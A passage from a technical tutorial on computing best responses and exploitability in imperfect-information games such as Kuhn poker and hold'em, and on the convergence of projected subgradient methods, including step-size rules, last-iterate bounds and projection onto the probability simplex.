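Here chance(z) is the probability of the chance moves on the way to leaf z, and payoff(z) is what player 2 receives there. x(z) is the probability that player 1 makes the moves leading to z, which is the entry of x for player 1's last sequence before z. Similarly, y*(z) is the entry of y* for player 2's last sequence before z.

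Stage 1 computes the vector Aᵀx without storing A, and stage 4 computes Ay* in the same way. Stage 2 makes all the decisions. When it reaches an information set I, the total for each action a is

value[I, a] = r(I, a) + the sum of V(I′) over the information sets I′ that can come next,

where r(I, a) is the weighted payoff from leaves at which a was player 2's last action, and V(I′) is the value of the best action at I′. The procedure keeps the largest of these totals as V(I) and passes it up.

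### Kuhn poker against a random player

If player 1 takes every action in Kuhn poker with probability ½, the entries of x are ½ for each opening check or bet, and ¼ for each fold or call after player 1 checks and player 2 bets.

At one information set, player 2 holds the queen and player 1 has checked. If player 2 bets, four leaves can follow, because player 1 has the jack or the king and then folds or calls. Each leaf has weight 1/6 × 1/4 = 1/24. Player 2 wins one point if player 1 folds either card, wins two if player 1 calls with the jack, and loses two if player 1 calls with the king. The total for betting is (1 + 1 + 2 − 2)/24 = 1/12. If player 2 checks, it wins one point against the jack and loses one against the king, for a total of 0, so betting is better. The table gives the totals for all six information sets.

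| Player 2's card | Check after a check | Bet after a check | Fold to a bet | Call a bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | −2/12 | −1/12 | −2/12 | −4/12 |
| Queen | 0 | 1/12 | −2/12 | 0 |
| King | 2/12 | 3/12 | −2/12 | 4/12 |

Player 2's best reply is to bet after every check, call a bet with the queen or king, and fold the jack. Its value is the sum of the best totals:

(−1 + 1 + 3 − 2 + 0 + 4)/12 = 5/12.

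The value of the game to player 2 is 1/18, so player 1 loses a further 13/36 of an ante per hand by playing at random.

### Why an information set needs a single value

When player 2 has the queen and faces a bet, calling is better against the jack and folding is better against the king. A procedure that chose separately at each position would do both, and would value this information set at (2 − 1)/12 = 1/12 instead of 0. It would then return f(x) = ½, which a player could earn only by seeing the other card. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, avoid the same mistake in a search-based method. They don't start the search from the true hidden cards, because the resulting reply would depend on cards the player can't see.

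The right choice also depends on how often player 1 reaches each position. If player 1 bets the jack with probability j and the king with probability k, calling with the queen is worth (2j − 2k)/6 and folding is worth −(j + k)/6, so calling is better when 3j > k. Player 2 should therefore call against the random player, who bets both cards equally often, but fold against someone who bets the king more than three times as often as the jack.

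Dividing the weights by their sum would give player 2's beliefs about the other card, but this step is unnecessary because it would scale both totals by the same factor. Skipping it also avoids dividing by zero at information sets that player 1 never lets player 2 reach.

### Why the choices can start at the bottom

Stage 1 does not use player 2's own probabilities, although player 2 may have made several moves on the way to a leaf. Under perfect recall, all positions in an information set follow the same sequence of player 2's actions, so player 2's earlier choices multiply the weights of these positions by the same number. Those choices may determine whether player 2 reaches the information set, but they do not affect which action is best there. Player 2 can therefore choose the best action at a later information set before deciding what to do at earlier ones.

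Perfect recall also splits the problem into independent parts. After a given action, player 2 may face any of several information sets, depending on what the others do. A choice at one of them never affects the payoff from another, so player 2 can maximize each payoff separately and add the results. In Kuhn poker, player 2 moves once per hand, so the six decisions do not interact and player 2 can find the best of 64 pure replies with six comparisons between two numbers.

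Stages 1 and 4 visit each leaf once, and stages 2 and 3 visit each action at each information set once. In the 52-rank version of the game, player 2 has 2 × 10³¹ pure replies, but the tree has 13,260 leaves and player 2 makes only 104 comparisons. If the probabilities are passed down from each node to the next during the traversal, the total work is proportional to the size of the tree. The same procedure, run on a larger tree, also finds the best way to disobey a mediator's recommendations.

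Finding a best response sometimes takes less than a full pass. Bošanský, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2014), in *An Exact Double-Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information*, solve games by repeatedly finding best responses and adding them to a smaller, restricted game. Their search skips branches that the opponent never plays. Within an information set, it examines the most likely positions first and drops an action once it could not catch up with the best action so far, even if every remaining position gave it the highest possible payoff.

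### Reading the subgradient

Stage 4 gives the subgradient g = Ay* for the random player. Each entry is the amount player 2's reply earns from one of player 1's sequences, weighted by the probability of the deals.

| Player 1's card | Bet | Check, then fold | Check, then call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | +2/3 | +1/3 | +2/3 |
| Queen | +1/6 | +1/3 | 0 |
| King | −1/2 | +1/3 | −2/3 |

The entries for the opening checks themselves are zero, because player 2 bets after every check and the hand never ends there.

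- If player 1 bets the king, player 2 folds the jack and loses 1, or calls with the queen and loses 2. Each deal has probability 1/6, so the entry is (−1 − 2)/6 = −1/2.
- If player 1 bets the queen, player 2 folds the jack and loses 1, or calls with the king and wins 2, which gives +1/6.
- If player 1 bets the jack, player 2 calls with both other cards and wins 2 each time, which gives +2/3.

These numbers measure what player 2 gains, so player 1 wants them to be low. Player 1 can only bet more often by checking less often, so the entry for a bet has to be compared with player 2's gain when player 1 checks and then folds or calls half the time, rather than judged by its sign alone. That gain is −1/6 for the king, +1/6 for the queen and +1/2 for the jack.

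Raising the probability of betting the king from 0.5 to 0.6 therefore changes f by 0.1 × (−1/2 + 1/6) = −1/30. The same change with the jack raises f by 1/60. With the queen, f stays the same because the entries for betting and checking are equal, though both are positive. Player 1 can therefore lower f by betting the king more and the jack less. Player 2 has a single best action at each of its six decisions, so f has an ordinary gradient here and these figures are exact for small changes.

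Player 1 could also change its plans after a check. The bottom-up pass for player 1 against y* therefore moves values up through two layers of decisions. Facing a bet after a check, player 1 does best to fold the jack, at a cost of 1/3, and to call with the queen and king, at costs of 0 and −2/3. These costs feed into the cost of checking at the opening move, which the pass compares with the cost of betting, 2/3 with the jack, 1/6 with the queen and −1/2 with the king. Checking has the lower cost with all three cards. With the king, player 1 should now check and wait for player 2 to bet, since an opening bet would make player 2 fold the jack.

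This plan would win player 1 an average of 1/3 per hand against y*. But if player 1 adopted it, player 2 would stop bluffing, bet only with the king and win an average of 1/6 per hand. The subgradient describes f accurately only while y* remains the best reply.

### Ties and forgetful players

When two actions have the same total, the algorithm chooses between them with a tie-breaking rule, which may greatly affect the subgradient. If player 1 never bets, for example, every total after a bet is zero. The subgradient's entry for betting the jack is then −1/3 if player 2 plans to fold every card and +2/3 if it plans to call with the queen and king. Bošanský and colleagues leave the reply undefined at information sets that play never reaches. This does not affect the reply's value, but a program that needs a subgradient has to choose actions there too.

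The totals also give a compact description of all the best responses. For any reply y,

xᵀAy = f(x) − the sum of y[I, a] · (V(I) − value[I, a]) over all of player 2's actions.

Each term measures how much y loses by putting weight on an action that falls short of the best one at that information set. A reply is optimal exactly when it gives zero weight to every action with a positive shortfall. One pass is therefore enough to describe the whole set of optimal replies, even when that set has exponentially many corners.

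Without perfect recall, choosing the best action separately at each information set can fail to find the best response. Suppose a player chooses A or B, forgets which, and then chooses a or b. The payoffs are 3 for A then a, 0 for A then b, −2 for B then a, and 2 for B then b. The second information set contains two positions, one after A and one after B, so the best choice there depends on the first choice. If the bottom-up pass simply adds the payoffs at the two positions, the total is 3 − 2 = 1 for a and 0 + 2 = 2 for b. The pass therefore picks b, then B, and the player earns 2 instead of 3.

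Checking all four plans is easy here, but in general the decisions can depend on each other in exponentially many combinations. Farina (2024) warns in *Foundations of extensive-form games* that solving a game without perfect recall can be intractable. For a team treated as one forgetful player, even finding the best response is NP-hard, as explained in the previous section.

### Exact best responses in large games

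A single pass still takes a long time if the tree is large enough. Two-player limit Texas hold'em has 9.17 × 10¹⁷ game states, and a program that visited three billion states per second would need about ten years to visit them all. In *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011) made four changes that reduced the calculation to about a day without approximating anything.

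- They walked through the public tree, which contains only what an onlooker could see: the bets and the shared cards. At each node the program handles all of a player's possible hands together. It passes down a list of the probabilities that the opponent would arrive with each hand, and passes back up a list of values. There are up to 1,326 hands, and looking up the opponent's strategy once for all of them made the calculation roughly 110 times faster, by their estimate.
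- They sped up the showdowns. Comparing each of n hands with each of the opponent's n hands takes about n² steps. But a hand's value depends only on the total probability of the weaker hands minus that of the stronger ones. After sorting the hands by strength, a program can update these totals as it moves up the list, in about n steps. A small correction removes opposing hands that would use the same cards. In hold'em this was 7.7 times faster than comparing every pair, including the time for sorting.
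- They merged deals that differ only in the names of the suits, which made the public tree 21.5 times smaller. This requires the strategy under evaluation to treat such deals identically.
- They split the tree into 24,570 independent parts. Each took about 4.5 minutes, for a total of 76 days on one processor, or just over a day on 72.

The first two changes use the structure of poker to multiply by A quickly. The second works because consecutive rows of payoffs at a showdown are very similar.

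The team used the new program to measure competition poker agents against their worst possible opponents. They defined exploitability as the best reply's average winnings over the two seats, in thousandths of a big blind per game. The least exploitable agent they tested from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition could lose 135, and another, Rockhopper, could lose 300. Yet the two were almost level when they played each other, so match results had shown little of this difference. For comparison, an agent that folds every hand loses 750, and human professionals' rule of thumb is that winning 50 is a good rate.

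The calculation also exposed a problem with how researchers usually solved poker. They grouped similar hands together to make a simpler game, solved that game, and used the resulting strategy in the full game. When Johanson and colleagues followed two such runs of CFR, exploitability kept falling in the simplified game, but in the full game it fell quickly at first and then slowly rose. They compared this to overfitting in machine learning. A low value of f in a simplified game therefore doesn't guarantee a low value in the full game.

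Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2026) released software that computes exact best responses in five games, and used it to compare learning algorithms in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*. One is liar's dice, in which each player secretly rolls two five-sided dice and the players bid on the combined result. The other four are versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex on a three-by-three board in which players can't see each other's moves. A player who tries to take an occupied cell loses the turn in the "abrupt" versions and tries another cell in the classical ones.

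| Game | States | Information sets | Time for best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's dice | 236 million | 15.7 million | 11 seconds |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 19.9 billion | 6.0 million | 27 seconds |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 27.1 billion | 23.3 million | 27 seconds |
| Dark Hex | 19.1 billion | 6.1 million | 47 seconds |
| Abrupt dark Hex | 29.3 billion | 27.3 million | 47 seconds |

These times are for a 24-core machine with 256 gigabytes of memory. OpenSpiel, a widely used game-research library, ran out of memory on all five. The software of Rudolph and colleagues stores strategies in sequence form, which is about a thousand times more compact than the game trees, and generates payoffs as it needs them. After computing Ay and Aᵀx, it finds both players' best responses with the bottom-up pass. That pass takes time proportional to the number of information sets, so most of the computation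 is in the multiplications. For the board games, the software divides the multiplications among processors according to the first two moves.

In these measurements, one best response is enough to evaluate a finished strategy, but a subgradient method needs a new one at every iteration. A thousand best responses at 47 seconds each would take about 13 hours. At the speed Johanson and colleagues reached in limit hold'em, a thousand for one seat would take about a year and a half on their 72 processors.

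### Learned and sampled replies

No-limit hold'em has around 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, far too many to traverse exactly, so researchers look for a good reply that may not be optimal. Local best response, a method designed for poker, tracks the hands the opponent may hold, looks only one action ahead, and estimates the rest by assuming that only checks and calls will follow. It can beat many strong programs, but Timbers and colleagues point out that it often wins less when it has more bet sizes to choose from, although a true best response could ignore the extra ones.

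Their own method, approximate best response, replaces the poker rule with a neural network trained by playing repeatedly against the fixed strategy. During a search, the program samples the opponent's hidden information from the exact probabilities implied by that strategy. The method therefore needs access to the opponent's strategy, and the list of possible hidden states must be small enough to store.

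Timbers and colleagues compared the learned reply with the exact one in small games by measuring the total that both players could gain by deviating. In Leduc hold'em, against a player who acts at random, the exact figure is 4.74. The method found 4.72 when it stored a separate estimate for each situation, and 4.07, or 86% of the exact figure, with a neural network. The exact calculation took 30 microseconds and the learned one 150 seconds, five million times as long, so learning a reply only makes sense when the exact calculation is infeasible.

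They also tested both approximate methods in a version of no-limit hold'em with few bet sizes, against simple opponents whose exploitability is known. Against a random player, the learned reply found 99% of the possible gain and local best response found 65%. Against a player who always calls, the learned reply found 69% and local best response found 99%, because its built-in assumption was correct for this opponent.

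In chess, the learned reply could exploit a program trained for 50,000 steps, but not versions trained for 100,000 or more. Timbers and colleagues suspect that it never won a game against the later versions and so had no wins to learn from. Its failure is therefore little evidence of whether those versions had weaknesses. In Go, the method beat a much stronger program by steering towards final positions that the program wrongly judged to be wins under the computer's scoring rules.

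### What an inexact reply gives

The payoff of any reply y′ is a lower bound on f(x). If an approximate method finds no profitable reply, a better method may still find one. Showing that a strategy is safe requires an upper bound on f(x), which a failed search does not provide.

When a program estimates payoffs by sampling, even the lower bound can come out too high. Suppose two actions are each worth 0, and their independent estimates are each equally likely to be 1 or −1. The higher estimate averages ½, although the true value is 0. The program must therefore choose its reply first and then estimate its payoff from new games.

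An inexact reply also gives an approximate subgradient. Suppose y′ falls short of the best response by ε, so that xᵀAy′ = f(x) − ε. For any other strategy z, the opponent could still use y′, so

f(z) ≥ zᵀAy′ = f(x) − ε + (Ay′)·(z − x).

This is the subgradient inequality with an error of ε, and g′ = Ay′ is called an ε-subgradient. If f(z) is lower than f(x) by more than ε, then g′·(z − x) must be negative, and a short enough step against g′ still moves x closer to z. This isn't guaranteed when z improves on x by ε or less. Descent can therefore keep making progress until f is within about ε of its minimum. But the ε of an approximate method is usually unknown, and it may change as x changes.

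*ApproxED* (2023) applies descent of this kind to continuous games, where players choose from a continuous range of actions and there is no finite tree to traverse. It minimises an estimate of how much players can gain by deviating, using either learned best-response functions or a collection of candidate replies. In its experiments, both versions outperformed earlier methods.

Descent may favour strategies that the approximate method fails to exploit. In Kuhn poker, for example, suppose the method finds only a cautious reply, which bets or calls with the king and otherwise checks or folds. Against the random player this reply earns 1/12, while a best response earns 5/12. By the shortfall formula, the reply loses 1/12 each by not betting the jack and the queen after a check, and 2/12 by not calling with the queen.

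The resulting ε-subgradient has an error of 1/3, just below the 13/36 by which f at the random strategy exceeds its minimum, so a short enough step still brings player 1 closer to every equilibrium strategy. But the step changes the probability of betting the jack in the wrong direction. In the cautious reply, player 2 folds the queen to a bet, which makes bluffing with the jack look profitable. If player 1 changes only this probability, from 0.5 to 0.6, the estimate of f falls from 0.083 to 0.058, while the true value rises from 0.417 to 0.433.

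## The projected subgradient step and how fast it converges

Once a best response has supplied the subgradient g, the rest of the loop is a single formula:

x ← Π(x − αg).

The step size α is called η in the outline of the loop. Π is the projection onto the strategy polytope, and the next section explains how to compute this projection. *A Minimax Analysis of the Last Iterate of the SubGradient Method* (Beretta, Cesari and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to a 1962 work by Naum Shor, a Soviet mathematician from Kyiv. In 1969, Boris Polyak added a step-size rule that is still widely used.

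Because a step can raise f, the convergence proof tracks the distance to a minimiser.

### The distance inequality

Let x* be a strategy that minimises f, let f* be the minimum, and let x⁺ = Π(x − αg) be the next iterate. Projecting onto a polytope never takes a point further from any point of the polytope, and x* is in the polytope, so

‖x⁺ − x*‖² ≤ ‖x − αg − x*‖² = ‖x − x*‖² − 2α g·(x − x*) + α²‖g‖².

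By the subgradient inequality, g·(x − x*) is at least f(x) − f*. Hence

‖x⁺ − x*‖² ≤ ‖x − x*‖² − 2α(f(x) − f*) + α²‖g‖².

Weraarchakul and Zheng (2026) point out in *Distance-Certified Polyak-type Stepsizes for Subgradient Methods under Hölder Growth* that most convergence proofs for subgradient methods start from this line. The middle term is the progress, which grows in proportion to α, and the last term is the overshoot, which grows with α². A step is sure to bring x closer to x* if α is less than 2(f(x) − f*)/‖g‖², so a fixed step size brings x closer while f(x) is high but may move it away near the minimum.

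Now add up the inequality over T iterates x₁, …, x_T. The distances cancel in pairs, except for the first and the last. If the starting distance is at most D and no subgradient is longer than G, the average gap between f(x_t) and f* is at most

D²/(2αT) + αG²/2.

The first term is the cost of travelling from the starting point, and it shrinks as T grows. The second is the cost of overshooting, and it stays however long the method runs. The sum is smallest at α = D/(G√T), where the two terms are equal and the bound becomes

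DG/√T.

To guarantee an accuracy of ε, the method therefore needs T = (DG/ε)² iterations with α = ε/G².

This bound on the average of the values f(x₁), …, f(x_T) also holds for the values of two strategies that the player can use. The best iterate has a value no higher than the average value. The average of the iterates, x̄ = (x₁ + … + x_T)/T, also has a value no higher than that, because f is convex. In a game, finding the best iterate takes no extra computation, since computing each best response also gives f(x_t), and keeping the average requires only one extra vector in memory. The argument does not bound the value of the last iterate.

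In Kuhn poker, the uniformly random strategy for player 1 is at distance √1.25 ≈ 1.12 from one of player 1's optimal strategies, which bets the jack with probability 11/48. The longest subgradient from any of player 2's 64 pure replies has length √(19/9) ≈ 1.45. Starting from the uniformly random strategy with step size α ≈ 0.0047, the method needs about 26,400 iterations to guarantee a strategy within 0.01 antes per hand of the optimum. Each further decimal place of accuracy requires 100 times as many iterations.

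That is a poor result for a game that a linear program with 18 unknowns solves exactly. But the number of sequences enters the formula only through D, which tends to grow with the number of information sets, and through G.

### A run of the two-by-two game

In the earlier two-by-two example, the player chooses U with probability p, and f(p) = max(3p − 1, 1 − 2p) has its minimum of 0.2 at p = 0.4. Suppose α = 0.1. When L is the best reply, subtracting α times the subgradient (2, −1) changes (p, 1 − p) to (p − 0.2, 1 − p + 0.1), whose entries add up to 0.9. The projection adds 0.05 to each entry, so p falls by 0.15 in all. When R is the best reply, the subgradient is (−1, 1) and the step raises p by 0.1. The entries still add up to 1, so the projection changes nothing. The table shows the iterates from p = 0.5, with the tie at p = 0.4 broken towards R.

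| Iterate | p | f(p) | Reply | Next p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | L | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.30 | R | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.35 | L | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.40 | R | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.20 | R | 0.50 |

The sixth iterate is the same as the first, so the method repeats these five points forever. The value rises on three of the five steps. On the fifth iterate the method is at the optimum, and it leaves at once for the worst point of the cycle. Yet the average of the five values of p is exactly 0.4. (The opponent's replies average out too: L appears two times in five, which is its equilibrium frequency.)

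The average of f over the cycle is 0.35, which is 0.15 above the minimum, and the distance inequality gives exactly this gap. The method ends each cycle where it began, so the starting and ending distances cancel, leaving only the overshoot term, which is half of α times the average squared length of the projected subgradients. The subgradient (2, −1) projects to (1.5, −1.5), which has squared length 4.5, and (−1, 1) has squared length 2. The average over the cycle is (2 × 4.5 + 3 × 2)/5 = 3, and half of α times 3 is 0.15. The inequality is exact here because f is a straight line on each side of its minimum.

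With a smaller step, the method ends in a smaller cycle but takes longer to reach it. For α = 0.01, it takes six steps to get from 0.5 to 0.41, then repeats the values 0.41, 0.395, 0.405, 0.39 and 0.40, with an average gap of 0.015.

### Choosing the step size

A constant step must be chosen to suit a fixed number of iterations. If the player stops much earlier, the error due to the distance from the starting point is still large, and running longer does not remove the error due to overshooting. The usual alternative is a diminishing step such as α_t = c/√t. These steps shrink to zero, which removes the overshoot, but their sum grows without limit, so the method can reach a minimiser from any distance. On a bounded set such as a strategy polytope, the average iterate then converges at a rate of 1/√T for every T, so the player can stop at any time.

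Geometrically decaying steps, α_t = cqᵗ with q below 1, shrink much faster. Their sum is finite, which limits how far the method can move, so it can stall before reaching a solution. In the two-by-two game, a first step of 0.01 that halves each time can lower p by at most 0.015 × 2 = 0.03, and the method stalls at 0.47. With a first step of 0.1, the same halving works very well, with p returning to 0.4 every four steps and the swings in between shrinking sixteenfold each time.

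Polyak's rule takes the step that minimises the right-hand side of the distance inequality:

α = (f(x) − f*)/‖g‖².

Substituting this gives

‖x⁺ − x*‖² ≤ ‖x − x*‖² − (f(x) − f*)²/‖g‖²,

so the distance to every minimiser can only fall. Adding up these inequalities shows that the best iterate is within DG/√T of the optimum, a proof that *Stochastic Polyak Step-size for SGD* (2020) sets out in full. The player doesn't need to know D, G or T. From p = 0.5 in the two-by-two game, the gap is 0.3. With the trimmed subgradient (1.5, −1.5), the step is 0.3/4.5, and p lands exactly on 0.4. With the untrimmed (2, −1), the step is 0.3/5, p lands on 0.41, and each later step removes nine tenths of the remaining error.

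| Rule | Step α_t | What the player must know | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | D/(G√T) | D, G and T | DG/√T for the best or average iterate |
| Diminishing | c/√t | nothing, though a good c depends on D and G | order 1/√T for the average, at every T |
| Geometric | cqᵗ | D, G and how steeply f grows | constant-factor progress per step if c and q suit f |
| Polyak | (f(x) − f*)/‖g‖² | f* | DG/√T for the best iterate, and faster if f grows steeply |

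Polyak's rule requires knowing f*, which in a zero-sum game is the value of the game and usually part of what the player wants to compute. This value is known to be zero in any symmetric zero-sum game, such as rock-paper-scissors. One can also choose both players' strategies together and minimise the total that the two could gain by deviating, which has a minimum of zero in every zero-sum game. Otherwise the player has to estimate f*. Hazan and Kakade (2019), in *Revisiting the Polyak step size*, start from a lower bound on f* and refine it as they go. In a game, the worst-case payoff of any opponent strategy is such a bound. He, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *New Results on the Polyak Stepsize*, find that estimating f* increases the computation by a factor of order log(1/ε).

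### The limit for black-box methods

No choice of steps can improve on DG/√T in the worst case. Zamani and Glineur (2023), in *Exact convergence rate of the last iterate in subgradient methods*, credit the exact bound to Yoel Drori and Marc Teboulle. The bound applies to every method that uses only values and subgradients of f and whose steps are combinations of the subgradients already computed.

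A maximum of coordinates is enough to prove it. Let

f(x) = G · max(x₁, …, xₙ, 0),

and start with every entry equal to D/√n. The minimum is 0 and the nearest minimiser is the origin, at distance D. A subgradient at any point where some entry is positive is G times the unit vector of a largest coordinate, so it leads the method to change only one entry. When several coordinates tie, the answer can always be one that the method has not yet seen. After N = n − 1 steps, at least one entry is therefore still at D/√n, and the value is still at least DG/√(N + 1). The average of N + 1 iterates, with the constant step above, achieves exactly this.

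The same function appears in a game where the player hides in one of n boxes and the opponent opens one. The opponent's best-response value is the largest of the player's n probabilities, and each best response reveals only which box is currently most likely.

The bound requires at least as many dimensions as iterations, so it doesn't rule out faster convergence when a method runs for many iterations on a small game. It also treats the problem as a black box, but algorithms for games can use the problem's structure. Linear programming uses the payoff matrix A directly, and first-order methods that exploit the form xᵀAy can converge faster than 1/√T.

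Zoll and Grimmer (2026), in *A Complete Characterization of Optimal Subgradient Methods for Lipschitz Convex Minimization*, describe every method with preset steps that attains the bound in the black-box setting. They match these methods one to one with the points of a polyhedron, and the averaged constant-step method is one of its corners. For runs of up to four steps, one method in this class is exactly optimal at every step, but no method is for longer runs.

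These methods do not take advantage of early oracle answers that are more favourable than the worst case. A method that adapts to such answers can give a better guarantee for the remaining steps. *Subgame Perfect Methods in Nonsmooth Convex Optimization* (Grimmer and Wang, 2025) shows that a cutting-plane method by Drori and Teboulle gives the best possible guarantee after every history of answers, a property the paper calls "subgame perfect", borrowing the term from game theory. The method has to solve a small optimisation problem at every iteration.

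### Linear growth and restarts

The worst-case function above has a different shape for each number of steps. A particular game has one fixed f, with finitely many flat pieces, and such a function cannot flatten out near its minimum. It satisfies

f(x) − f* ≥ μ · dist(x, X*)

for some μ > 0, where dist(x, X*) is the distance from x to the set of optimal strategies.

To see why, let x be any non-optimal strategy and z the optimal strategy closest to it. The value f must rise as soon as we move from z towards x, or some optimal strategy would be closer to x than z is. Because f is convex, its slope never decreases along the way. The initial slope also has a positive lower bound that holds for every such x. This bound follows because, as Alan Hoffman proved in 1952, the distance from a point to a polytope is at most a constant times the largest amount by which the point violates one of the polytope's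 inequalities. The optimal strategies are the points of X at which no reply earns more than f*, so the largest violation at x is f(x) − f*.

Polyak's rule exploits this growth automatically. Since f(x) − f* is at least μ times the distance and ‖g‖ is at most G, each step multiplies the squared distance by at most 1 − μ²/G². This is called linear convergence, and it means that every further correct digit takes the same number of steps, roughly 4.6 (G/μ)² by this bound. Under the 1/√T guarantee, each digit takes a hundred times as many steps as the previous one.

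Restarts achieve much the same without f*:

1. Run T = 4(G/μ)² iterations with the constant step D/(G√T). The average iterate is then within DG/√T = μD/2 of the optimal value.
2. By linear growth, its distance from an optimal strategy is at most D/2.
3. Start again from the average with D replaced by D/2, which also halves the step size.

Each round halves the distance in a fixed number of steps. Wang (2025), in *Optimal Subgradient Methods for Lipschitz Convex Optimization with Error Bounds*, traces restarting to Nemirovski and Nesterov. Wang also shows that a smooth geometric schedule, starting at μD/G² and shrinking by a factor of √(1 − μ²/G²) per step, matches the guarantee of Polyak's rule whenever μ is at most G/√2. If the dimension is large enough, no method whose steps are combinations of past subgradients can guarantee a faster decrease in distance, even when f* is known. The function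 Wang uses to prove this is again a maximum of pieces, which reveal one new coordinate at a time.

Knowing f* helps when growth is steep. Wang compares two V-shaped functions that have the same value and can return the same slope at the starting point. One has its minimum there, and the other has its minimum a distance of 1 away. Any method that uses only the value and slope must take the same first step on both, so it ends up at least ½ from one of the minima. Polyak's rule also uses f*, so it stays at the first minimum and reaches the second in one step.

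The trouble with linear convergence is that μ may be tiny. Suppose the player secretly sets two coins to heads or tails and the opponent guesses both, winning or losing 1 point on the first coin and 0.01 on the second. If u and v are the differences between the probabilities of heads and tails for each coin, then

f = |u| + 0.01|v|,

which is a maximum of four linear functions. From "always heads" on both coins, one Polyak step brings u to about −0.01 and v to about 0.99. After that, u flips sign at every step, and |u| and v both shrink by only 0.02% per step. Each further correct digit takes about 11,500 steps. With a stake of 0.001 on the second coin, it would take over a million.

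The subgradient points almost entirely along u, across the valley, while the remaining distance is along v. In this game the player could use a separate step size for each coin. In a large game tree, the stakes at different information sets also differ enormously, because rarely reached positions have tiny weights, but the mismatches are harder to correct.

Even so, slow linear convergence can beat the general bound. The first Polyak step brings f from 1.01 down to about 0.02, and reaching 0.001 takes about 15,000 steps. The constant-step bound guarantees that value only after two million steps.

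Restarts and geometric schedules also need a value for μ, which is rarely known for a large game. If the player assumes too large a μ, the steps shrink too soon and the method stalls, as it did at p = 0.47. Weraarchakul and Zheng's method still needs μ, along with a starting upper bound on the distance to the optimum, but it doesn't need f* or G. It keeps an upper bound on the current distance and chooses each step to minimise the worst-case distance afterwards. In a test with linear growth in 50 dimensions, it clearly beat three preset schedules, including a restarted one, but Polyak's rule with the exact f* was fastest.

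### The last iterate

Many programs return the final strategy rather than the average or the best one, sometimes because the alternatives are impractical. If a neural network represents the strategy, for example, averaging the network's weights does not average the strategies, and evaluating f exactly to find the best iterate may take too much computation.

Ohad Shamir and Tong Zhang proved in 2013 that with steps of order 1/√t the last iterate is within order (log T)/√T of the optimum. They asked, for a closely related class of functions, whether the extra logarithm was real, a question that Harvey, Liaw and Randhawa (2024), in *Tight analyses for subgradient descent*, take up. It is real for the usual schedules. For constant steps, Zamani and Glineur found the exact worst case, with matching functions that are once more maxima of linear pieces. After N steps of the standard size, the last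 iterate is within

(DG/√(N + 1)) · (5/4 + ¼ ln N)

of the optimum. The best constant step for this purpose is somewhat smaller and replaces the bracket by √(1 + ¼ ln N). In the Kuhn poker run of 26,400 iterations, the guarantee of 0.01 for the average becomes 0.038 for the last iterate, or 0.019 with the better constant step.

Zamani and Glineur also showed how to eliminate the loss. Let the step size decrease in a straight line towards zero, so that step k is

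α_k = D(N + 1 − k)/(G(N + 1)^{3/2}).

The last iterate is then within DG/√(N + 1), which is the black-box limit. In the two-by-two game, nine steps of 0.09, 0.08, …, 0.01 take p from 0.5 through 0.365, 0.445, 0.34, 0.40, 0.45, 0.39, 0.42 and 0.39 to 0.40. Landing exactly on the optimum is luck, but the swings narrow toward the end.

This schedule only works if the player fixes N in advance. Kornowski and Shamir (2026), in *Gradient Descent's Last Iterate is Often (slightly) Suboptimal*, proved that when the stopping time is unknown, no preset schedule can guarantee a last iterate better than order √((log T)/T). The run might end after any step, so every step has to be small, but the steps must also add up to enough to cover the starting distance. Only steps close to 1/√t meet both requirements, and at that size the logarithm appears. Steps of order 1/√(t log t) attain the best possible rate.

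That rate holds even with noisy subgradients, such as those obtained by sampling the game. Noise does more harm with plain 1/√t steps. *The Last Iterate of the Projected Stochastic Subgradient Method Pays a Logarithm* (2026) proves that the expected error of the last iterate can then be of order (log n)/√n, even when x is a single number.

Without noise, a low dimension helps. Beretta and colleagues proved that with the best constant step, the worst-case error of the last iterate is of order DG√(min(d, log n)/n) after n iterates in d dimensions. The central part of their proof shows that the last iterate's error exceeds the best iterate's by at most dαG². This matters mostly for small games, because log n is below 30 for runs of up to ten trillion iterations, and a strategy in a large game has far more than 30 entries.

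Step-size rules that adapt to the subgradients can converge more slowly. Zamani and Glineur (2024), in *Exact Convergence rate of the subgradient method by using Polyak step size*, proved that the last iterate under Polyak's rule converges only at a rate of N^(−1/4) in the worst case, so one more digit of accuracy may take 10,000 times as many steps. They restore the optimal rate either with a modified step that depends on N or with a momentum term, which repeats part of the previous movement and doesn't require choosing N in advance. Preobrazhenskaia, Sidorov and colleagues (2026), in *Last Iterate Convergence of AdaGrad-Norm for Convex Non-Smooth Optimization*, found the same N^(−1/4) rate for AdaGrad-Norm, a popular rule that reduces the step size as the sum of the squared lengths of past subgradients grows.

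For any fixed finite game, Polyak's rule eventually converges faster than this slow rate. Under linear growth, each step shrinks the distance to the optimal strategies by a constant factor. Since f(x) − f* is at most G times that distance, the value of the last iterate also converges linearly. But if μ is no larger than in the two-coin game, a realistic run may end before the linear bound becomes tighter than the slower one.

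## Projecting back onto the set of strategies

A step against the subgradient usually leaves the strategy polytope. Each entry of x moves according to its own entry of g, so nothing keeps the entries consistent with one another, and a long enough step makes some of them negative. Take the random player in Kuhn poker again. With the jack, the entries for checking, betting, folding and calling (x₀, x₁, x₆ and x₇) are ½, ½, ¼ and ¼, and the matching entries of g are 0, 2/3, 1/3 and 2/3. A step of size 0.3 therefore leads to

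w = (0.5, 0.3, 0.15, 0.05).

The two opening entries now add up to 0.8 instead of 1, and x₆ + x₇ is 0.2 although x₀ is still 0.5. The projection restores both equations while moving w as little as possible.

### Projecting onto one probability distribution

In a matrix game the polytope is a simplex, the set of non-negative vectors whose entries add up to 1. Carreira-Perpiñán and Wang (2013), in *Projection onto the probability simplex*, give a short proof of a well-known algorithm for this case:

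1. Sort the entries of w from largest to smallest, as u₁ ≥ u₂ ≥ … ≥ uₙ.
2. Let λⱼ = (1 − u₁ − … − uⱼ)/j, and find the largest j for which uⱼ + λⱼ is positive.
3. Add this λⱼ to every entry of w, and replace any negative results by 0.

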